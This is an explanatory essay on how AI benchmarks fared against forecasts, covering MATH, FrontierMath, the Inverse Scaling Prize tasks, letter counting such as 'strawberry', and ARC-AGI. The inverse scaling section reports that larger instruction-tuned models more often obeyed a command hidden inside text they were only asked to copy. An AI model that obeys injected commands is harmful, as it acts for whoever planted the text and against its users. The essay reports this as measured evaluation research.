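In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate predictions with money. Forecasters estimated the best score that any system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) compared the estimates with the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

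| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to cause errors) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given probabilities as well as single numbers, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of their distributions. This may be partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the actual score of 50.3% was at roughly the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, four years later. Steinhardt had been surprised when the Hypermind forecasters predicted more than 50% for 2025.

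The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google released the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had been released a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasts would have been too optimistic. The forecasters failed to foresee a sudden jump, which forecasts that extend a slow trend usually miss. The MMLU error is perhaps a more ordinary kind of mistake.

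Forecasts improved after people had seen Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a prediction for the MATH score in June 2023, and the actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) attributes that score to a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained on step-by-step solutions to MATH's practice problems, using only those that ended in the right answer. GPT-4 was probably also larger and better trained than Minerva. The second big gain therefore came from both pretraining and targeted training, and too little is public about GPT-4 to separate their effects properly.

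None of these scores involved a calculator. A reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that GPT-4 with a code interpreter had since reached 84.3%. Another reader objected to counting that score because a short script can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possibilities.

### Harder mathematics: FrontierMath

A 95% score leaves little room to measure progress, so testers moved to harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is the hardest part of a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem in the collection would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days.

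OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Together, the two runs solved eight different problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% and solved one problem that no model had solved before.

Both models took the test before Epoch AI revised it in June 2026, correcting 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removing 7. Their scores may be too low, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong.

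OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used before the revision, along with their solutions, which could have helped its models. If it had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, the model should have done better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. It solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, although with so few problems the difference could be chance. The models can also run Python code while they work, whereas Minerva had no tools.

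Unsolved problems remain much harder. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system had $300 of computing per question to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). This is a far harder test than the one Hendrycks and colleagues set, since no person had solved the problems either.

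### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Bigger models improved slowly on MATH. A score that falls as models grow would be more serious, because it would suggest that the models are learning the wrong thing from training. One reason to expect this on some tasks is that a model that gets better at predicting human text also gets better at predicting clichés, common mistakes and misconceptions, which the user sometimes does not want.

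McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, a case for why the task mattered, and the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then ran the questions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants couldn't test, to catch tasks tailored to oddities of GPT-3. For each winning task, people also answered a sample of the questions and agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would do harm in practice.

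In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer given is that he decided wrongly. In all ten examples, people won if the bet was good and lost if it was bad.

The final question breaks the pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. His average result from such a bet is

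$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70$$

dollars, so he should not have played. A small model understands neither the odds nor the pattern and gets about half the questions right by guessing. A larger one notices that winners always decided well, answers that David did too, and falls below half. A model that works out the average, or at least sees that the odds were terrible, will get the question right. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

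#### Six reversals, four declines and one steady rise

Before GPT-4 came out, Google researchers showed that many of the declines did not continue. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the 11 tasks to PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest, and kept the contest's prompts and scoring. On six tasks the score fell with size and then rose again, which they called U-shaped scaling. The score kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues later added results for GPT-4 on some of the tasks.

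| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as size grows | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shaped | 100% |
| Modus Tollens | Accept "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | U-shaped | near perfect |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | U-shaped | below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its error | U-shaped | not reported |
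| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | U-shaped | not reported |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shaped | not reported |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | rises | near perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds something new | falls | good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | falls | mixed |
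| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | falls | not reported |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a text without obeying a command in it | falls | not reported |

A model's performance can follow a U-shape without the model solving the task. On Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and NeQA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones. Even the best model scored close to chance on NeQA, whose questions people find easy. A high score also doesn't always show the intended skill. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that tends to answer "Yes" will do well without using any logic. Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra are better examples of failures that larger models overcame.

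Some of the declines depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, PaLM's scores no longer fell steadily on any of the 11 tasks. When the example included its reasoning, scores rose with size on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine and NeQA, four of the tasks that had looked worst, though on Redefine this was partly because the small models got worse. Including the reasoning also brought scores on Modus Tollens close to 100% at every size.

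Both teams suggested a similar explanation for the reversals. Many of the tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one, such as judging a bet by whether it paid, and middle-sized models can do only the easier task, while larger ones can do the real one. McKenzie and colleagues thought this explanation fitted some of the winning tasks but were less sure about those in which the model has to override something it has memorised. GPT-4's result on Memo Trap supports their caution, since it did worse than every GPT-3 model. Memo Trap asks a model, for example, to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", when a model tends to prefer "fonder".

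On Prompt Injection, performance rose and then fell as models grew, the reverse of the U-shaped tasks. Small models could not copy the text, medium ones could, and the largest were more likely to obey the command hidden inside it. The worst performers were among the models trained to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to keep growing with size unless developers trained models to tell instructions apart from other text. The newest model in either paper is GPT-4, so these scores don't show how the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 would perform.

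### BIG-Bench Hard and the value of a fixed list

Anyone can make the record of predictions look good or bad by choosing which failures to include. A list written before the outcome was known is better evidence because its set of cases is fixed. The six reversals among the prize tasks are more informative when reported with the four declines. In Steinhardt's contest, the result on altered images, where progress was slower than expected, counts as much as the result on MATH.

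BIG-Bench Hard is a larger list of this kind. Suzgun and colleagues compiled it in 2022 from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how they chose the tasks. They dropped those with more than three parts, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores for comparison, or answers that a program couldn't mark reliably. Then they dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks include working out dates and evaluating logical expressions.

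The models had failed these tasks when they had to answer directly. Suzgun and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompts, and Wei and colleagues cite their results as evidence that writing out steps greatly improves performance on multi-step tasks. By early 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), and developers had stopped including the older benchmark in their reports. Those models differed from the 2022 models in size, training and prompting, so the rise can't be credited to any one of these. An average above 90% also doesn't prove that a model beats people on each of the 23 tasks.

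A fixed list of tasks has its own bias if the tasks were chosen because models failed them. Some will have been included because the models of the day had bad luck or a poor prompt, and the next models would have scored higher on those even without real progress. The Inverse Scaling Prize has the same bias, because its organisers kept tasks on which scores had fallen. Testing on private models reduces the bias but does not remove it.

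Google DeepMind's *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* replaced each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests similar skills. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in the first tests, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%.

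## Counting letters in words

One of the best-known failures of language models is miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". There are three, but in 2024 even the largest models often said there were two.

Many people took the error as a sign of a built-in limit. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) listed three popular explanations: models read tokens instead of letters, they have seen too little text broken up into letters, or their internal vectors are too small to keep track of many different letters. All three place the cause in the model's design or pretraining, so they imply that other models built the same way would fail too. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) also claimed that counting had barely improved as models grew from millions to billions of parameters.

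### What a model receives instead of letters

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, 2026). The model receives an ID number for each token and looks up a list of numbers it learned for that token in training. Nothing in the input shows how the token is spelled. Models can only infer the letters from the text they were trained on, according to *CUTE* (2024), a test of models' knowledge of their own tokens.

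To answer immediately, the model must have learned that "str" contains one "r", "aw" none and "berry" two, and it must add these up. It must also learn the spelling many times over, because a capital letter or an opening bracket changes the tokens. The variants of "strawberry" that Rabe and colleagues list use 22 different tokens in total.

Spelling the word out first makes each letter its own token, so the model no longer has to recall which letters are in "berry". It also lets the model write a running count after each letter instead of counting them all at once.

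Zhang and colleagues tested the two effects separately on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it random strings of the letters "a" and "b" and asked how many times "a" occurred, with 1,000 strings per condition. In one condition, the letters ran together, so the tokenizer merged them into chunks. In another, quotation marks and commas kept each letter in its own token.

| Length of string | Letters | Correct, answering at once | Correct, counting step by step |
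|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | run together | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| 10–20 | separated | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 | run together | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 30–40 | separated | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Each change helped somewhat on short strings, and the two together nearly solved the task. On long strings, neither helped much alone. Counting step by step made the model slightly worse when the letters weren't separated, presumably because it had more chances to misread a chunk.

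### How often models miscounted

GPT-4o found it harder to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" than in most words. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model miscounted the letter in 1,188 of 7,790 English words, or 15.25%.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, set a stricter test. They gave eight models 10,000 words and asked for the count of every letter in each word, so a single wrong count made the answer wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half. (The prompt used "strawberry" as its worked example, with the correct count.)

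Fu and colleagues then looked for what the difficult words had in common. Rare words were no harder than common ones. Errors correlated modestly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72), which is the word's length minus its number of different letters. Errors rose steeply once a letter occurred more than once, and most models could not correctly count letters that occurred more than twice. So the models usually detected that a letter was in the word but not how often it occurred, which made "strawberry", with its three r's, a difficult case.

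A much larger test gave a similar result. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text and tested seven models. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89.45% of the time. Across the models, accuracy fell as the true count rose, but the number of tokens hardly affected it.

Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter in a word. GPT-4o found the first occurrence of a letter only 64.65% of the time, and it did worse when the letter was inside a long token. Larger models did not always count more accurately. Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, got 71.65% of the counts right, compared with 61.90% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 81.21% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

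Xu and Ma tested the three explanations directly, using 500 words. GPT-4o counted a letter correctly in 82.4% of them, while eight open models scored from 27.2% to 60.8%. Xu and Ma then had the software pass each word to the models one letter at a time, which brought no clear improvement. When they split film reviews into separate letters, the models' accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive dropped only a little, so the models could evidently read text in that form. They also found no clear link between errors and the number of different letters in a word.

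Xu and Ma's finding on tokens conflicts less with that of Zhang and colleagues than it seems to. Xu and Ma compared ordinary answers without prompted reasoning, and under that condition Zhang and colleagues also found that separating the letters was far from enough. The two teams used different models and strings, which may explain the remaining difference. *StringLLM* (2024), a test of string processing, found a result between the two. Spaces between the characters raised scores, but Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters still averaged only 23.15% with a chain of thought.

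Xu and Ma also found that GPT-4o got perfect scores on all their counting tasks when they had it reason before answering. By the standard used for the other cases, the failure was therefore overcome on their test in 2024, in the same paper that examined why it was supposed to be inevitable. The model used more computation while answering, but had no new training or extra parameters.

### Strawberry, blueberry, cranberry

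Ordinary chatbot users do not ask for a chain of thought, and they kept finding errors. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users reported that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. One user formatted the word in several ways, including splitting it into single letters, and got the same wrong answer. ChatGPT sent some questions to a reasoning model and others to a faster one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this routing had been broken at the time.

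A programmer then bypassed the app and put the questions to ten models. Every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the "strawberry" question correctly all 100 times it was asked. In 274 runs of the "blueberry" question, most models again made no mistakes, but GPT-5 Chat, the version without extended reasoning, often answered three.

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced "at long last" that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". Users soon replied with "cranberry", which also has three, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026). One user's screenshot showed ChatGPT counting one "r" in "cranberry". TechRadar's reporter got a count of two for the same word from GPT-5.5, but the correct count for "strawberry".

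TechRadar speculated that OpenAI might have hard-coded the answer for particular words. Contamination could also explain the episode. The "strawberry" question had spread so widely since 2024 that its answer must appear on many web pages, so a model could have learned it in pretraining without anyone intending it.

It is also possible that letter counting had improved in general and that users found one of the remaining errors. Suppose a model counts correctly in 95% of all words. If people try 20 different words, the chance that at least one of them produces an error is

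$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%,$$

assuming that the errors are independent. With thousands of people trying, someone will post a failure within minutes. Even GPT-4o in 2024 counted the r's correctly in about 85% of words, so a success on one word and a failure on another could both have come from a model that had not changed at all.

The blueberry trials are better evidence of a special answer for "strawberry". Fu and colleagues' results suggest that three r's should be harder to count than two b's, yet GPT-5 Chat was right every time about "strawberry" and unreliable on "blueberry". Still, repeating a question 100 times only measures how reliably a model answers that question. Asking about 100 different words once each would have shown more about its ability to count.

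### Telling targeted training from a general gain

Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on words labelled with their number of r's, then tested it on the 7,790 words, which were not in the training set. They trained separate versions for "a" and "m" in the same way, and tested each version on all three letters. The table shows the share of words each version got wrong.

| Version of GPT-4o | Counting "r" | Counting "a" | Counting "m" |
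|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on "r" | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training on "r" removed about 95% of the errors with "r" and 86% of those with "m", but only 3% of those with "a". A tester would have concluded that the model could now count letters after checking only "r", or that it had learned a single letter after also checking "a". Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, but this can't be the whole explanation because it would not help with "m". They don't explain why "a" was the exception.

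The gain carried over to new words and partly to new letters. Conde and colleagues did not test whether the model also improved at related tasks, such as finding a letter's position, so the gain may not have extended to them.

Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a model on, but they can look for the same pattern in its scores. They would need to test the older and newer models with the same reasoning setting and no tools, because a model that spells the word out or runs a program can pass without having learned more about letters. The test should compare four groups of questions: the famous ones; words matched to them in length, number of tokens and number of repeated letters; made-up strings that cannot have appeared in the training data; and related tasks, such as locating a letter or reversing a word.

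If only the famous questions improve, the model has learned their answers. If the matched words and made-up strings also improve but the related tasks do not, it has learned to count letters and little else. Improvement in all four groups would suggest that it better understands how words are spelled. No published test of "strawberry" and "cranberry" has made this comparison. Rabe and colleagues note that models have improved on the standard "strawberry" question but still make mistakes on small variants of it, though their evidence is individual examples.

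### Open and closed models in 2026

The most recent systematic test, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026), covered eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks. In its character-counting task, models must give the length of a string, not the number of times a letter occurs in it. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. These models saw four solved examples and answered without extended reasoning, so the gain came with model size.

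Larger models did no better on another of the six tasks, in which the model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and must copy out the text between two numbered character positions. The Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters both succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the best of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, reached 6.75%. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so a person would also find the task slow and easy to get wrong by hand. A program can do it with one line of code, and Larni and colleagues recommend leaving such tasks to a program.

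Extended reasoning did not always help. Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% of the time with it.

Larni and colleagues tested no closed models and none with more than 32 billion parameters, so their results do not show what the leading systems can do. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) included closed models, the newest of which was GPT-5. Its 1,700 test items cover practical tasks that depend on individual characters, rather than asking for letter counts directly. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on some of these tasks. "Low" and "high" are settings for how much OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini may reason.

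| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a list of keystrokes | 0% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 32% | 97% | 86% | 98% |
| Mask phone, card and identity numbers | 59% | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 79% | 91% | 20% | 47% |
| Encode and decode simple ciphers | 25% | 40% | 14% | 38% |

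GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in too many ways for the first two columns to isolate a cause. The two o4-mini columns compare one model with itself and show that extra computation while answering accounts for a large part of the success on the harder tasks. Hou and colleagues found that reasoning models work around their tokens by writing them out one character at a time. This takes many more tokens. GPT-5 used an average of 10,103 on the cipher tasks, compared with 554 for GPT-4, and most of its answers still contained an error. The errors were small, and its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text.

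### Is it only a matter of input format?

A common defence of the models is that the failure comes from the form of their input and reveals little about their ability to reason. On this view, asking a language model about letters is like asking someone how many e's are in a word they have heard but never seen written.

Some experiments support the defence. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models of about 0.8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, but built the spelling of each token into one model's input. That model counted letters with 27.4% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for the other. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers split into smaller tokens. Where the scores differed clearly, the random strings were nearly always easier, although the models had never seen them. That is hard to explain unless the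 larger tokens in English words hide their letters.

But a model that gets nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong even when given the spelling has another problem too. Neither of Rabe and colleagues' models could reverse a single word. The models may have been too small, and larger ones might make better use of the spelling.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found that open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters often represented the correct letter count internally but failed to output it. The models had to give the count as the very next token, and they did little better than the 33% expected from guessing among one, two and three. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal values could often recover the right count. Datta and colleagues then copied internal values from one prompt into another to see which parts of the model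 changed the answer, and found that a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count. The larger models had the same problem as the smaller ones.

In a September 2026 case described in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026), ChatGPT's voice mode said on video that "seventeen" has three e's, spelled the word correctly letter by letter, and then repeated the count of three, when there are four. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions on to a stronger model but had not done so. The error is therefore not evidence about GPT-6. However, the voice mode miscounted letters it had just listed, which tokenization alone cannot explain.

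The defence is strong against the claim that "strawberry" shows language models cannot reason, because GPT-4o could already count letters in 2024 when it worked step by step. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the errors. A chatbot that can spell and count may still answer at once and get it wrong, and the user usually can't tell from the answer whether it counted. Such errors can matter, as in Hou and colleagues' masking task, where 14% of o4-mini's answers on its low setting hid the wrong digits or left some of a private number visible.

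## Abstract grid puzzles: ARC-AGI

A developer can usually give a model a particular skill, such as multiplying numbers or counting letters, by training it on enough examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2019 that tests of skill therefore cannot measure intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation he later co-founded, quotes his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much practice it has had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. On this view, a program that beats every human at Go after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who picks up the rules in an afternoon.

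Chollet built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He later renamed it ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and use it to draw the output for a new grid, with two attempts allowed.

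In a simple puzzle, the input grids might contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the output grids, the insides of the closed outlines have turned yellow and nothing else has changed. A solver who notices this can fill in the new grid correctly. The next puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, which children acquire very early. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

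### What Chollet expected of larger models

GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. A cruder program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won a 2020 competition with a score of about 20%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) points out that the best score had risen to only about 34% by early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over the same period.

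In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition with over $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) announced it by saying "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." Chollet explained his reasons that month to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described a language model as a large memory that stores patterns, including patterns of reasoning, and retrieves whichever one fits the question. A bigger model stores more patterns, so it is more useful and scores higher on most tests, but, he said, "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit". He thought the models could not put together a new procedure on the spot, which an unfamiliar puzzle requires.

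Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, though he did not rule it out. He also said in advance how he would judge such a result, more clearly than most people who believe in a limit do. If developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles, he would attribute the score to memorization. He would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to something truly new.

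One of Patel's two objections was that the models received each grid as a string of digits, which would baffle a person too. Chollet replied that the grids are small, and that a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles easily solves slight variations of them, so it can evidently read the format.

Patel's other objection, which turned out to matter more, was that many believers in scaling already expected models to need extra computation while answering, or reinforcement learning, and thought this would be fairly easy to add to a large pretrained model. Chollet answered that this was not a technical detail: "It is everything." Patel had also mentioned a small system by Jack Cole, with 240 million parameters, that had reached about 35%. Chollet attributed that score largely to a step of this kind called *test-time training*, in which the system trains briefly on each new puzzle's examples before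 it answers. Without that step, he said, it would score 1 or 2%.

### How ARC-AGI-1 fell

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published. With about 172 times as much computation per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, as Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). That was above both the 80% he had doubted and the 85% he had given Patel as the average for ordinary people recruited online. The threshold for the competition's grand prize was also 85%, but o3 was ineligible because the rules require an efficient, open-source system.

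In the cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated cost of $26 per puzzle. In the more expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize was paying people about $5 per puzzle. The estimates for o3 are rough, because OpenAI never released this version and ARC Prize has twice recalculated the cost from the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original figure of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

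OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. This broke no rule, because Chollet had published those puzzles so that systems could learn the format. It was also far fewer than the millions of puzzles he had warned about. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training helped.

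Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, but did not think it vindicated scaling. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. In his account, earlier models could only retrieve a stored procedure, while o3 built a new one by searching through possible chains of thought. He suggested that a second model might be guiding the search by rating how promising each chain was, but said he was speculating about how o3 worked.

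He appears to have been right about pretraining alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning, though it gives no scores. His forecast about language models is harder to defend. o3 is a language model that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning, which is close to the addition that Patel's believers in scaling had expected. Its last 12 points came from using 172 times as much inference compute, which is scaling in an ordinary sense. The two sides had disagreed mainly about whether this step beyond pretraining would be easy. It arrived within six months of the interview, but those who had expected a larger GPT-4 to be enough were wrong too.

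### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet had been working on a harder version since 2022. Early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would get over 95%. The format stayed the same, but a puzzle could now combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two people had solved.

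When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) presented its puzzles as exposing gaps in ability that scaling alone does not close. Models without reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning models scored in single digits. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.3%, according to eWeek. The winning team of the 2024 competition, which had reached 53.5% on the old puzzles with test-time training, scored 3% on the new ones. The best score was about 4%, for o3, although The Decoder noted that some of the o3 figures were projections.

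Scores rose quickly after that. The 2025 competition ended in November with a best result of 24%, from a 4-billion-parameter model that cost $0.20 per puzzle to run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 31% at about the same time. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%, and OpenAI reported 95.0% from its own testing. Both are above the 85% mark ARC Prize set for the grand prize, so this failure lasted less than a year and a half.

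### Refinement loops and a very small network

Chollet credited o3's success to a new way of using a language model. A year later, he and his colleagues identified a broader pattern among the systems that did well, which they call the *refinement loop*. The system proposes a solution, gets feedback, and uses it to propose a better one.

Grid puzzles suit this method because any proposed rule can be checked against the puzzle's examples. The rule must turn each example input into the known output, and if it fails on even one, it is wrong. Jeremy Berman's entry wrote candidate rules in English and kept improving the best ones. Eric Pang's wrote them as Python programs and built up a library of useful pieces. Test-time training also works this way, except that it adjusts the model's parameters instead of a written rule. Commercial reasoning models seem to do something similar in their chains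 of thought, where they often drop an idea that does not fit the examples and try another.

Running a model in a loop can raise its score without changing the model. The company Poetiq did this with Gemini 3 Pro and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, or about 38 times as much.

#### Seven million parameters

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and she did not pretrain it on text. It starts with a guess at the output grid and a set of internal working values. It updates the working values several times, using the puzzle and the current guess, and then uses them to revise the guess. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which would have been the best result on the second test when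 it came out.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle at hand, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, four times GPT-4o's share.

These results support Chollet's view that GPT-3 and GPT-4o did not fail because they had too few parameters. They also weaken the case that ARC-AGI-1 measures general intelligence, since a network that can do nothing but grid puzzles solves nearly half of them. But they do not explain most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2, where the systems that raised scores from 8% to 92.5% were large pretrained models with added reasoning training. Size alone was not enough, but no tiny network has come near the top scores.

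#### Training on the format

Developers may also have trained their models on puzzles of this kind. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model used these numbers for the two colours in its reasoning, so it must have learned the code in training.

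That is not surprising, because the public puzzles had been on the web since 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a more serious possibility. A developer could ask a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, check the answers, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this until it had practised on millions. The hidden test puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model trained this way would have seen something close to most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with both versions of the test, "either incidentally or intentionally".

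The colour code shows that ARC-AGI data were in Gemini's training data, but not that Google generated practice puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. If it raised them a lot, the condition Chollet set in 2024 applies, and the scores are weaker evidence against his argument than they appear. Researchers could test the size of the effect by giving the same models unfamiliar tasks in a different format.

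### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) launched such a test on 25 March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and made the hidden ones harder and different in kind, so that practice on the public games would help less.

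The score depends on how many actions a player needs, not just on whether it wins. If people need $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the AI system needs $a_l$, its score for the level is

$$S_l = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)\right]^2.$$

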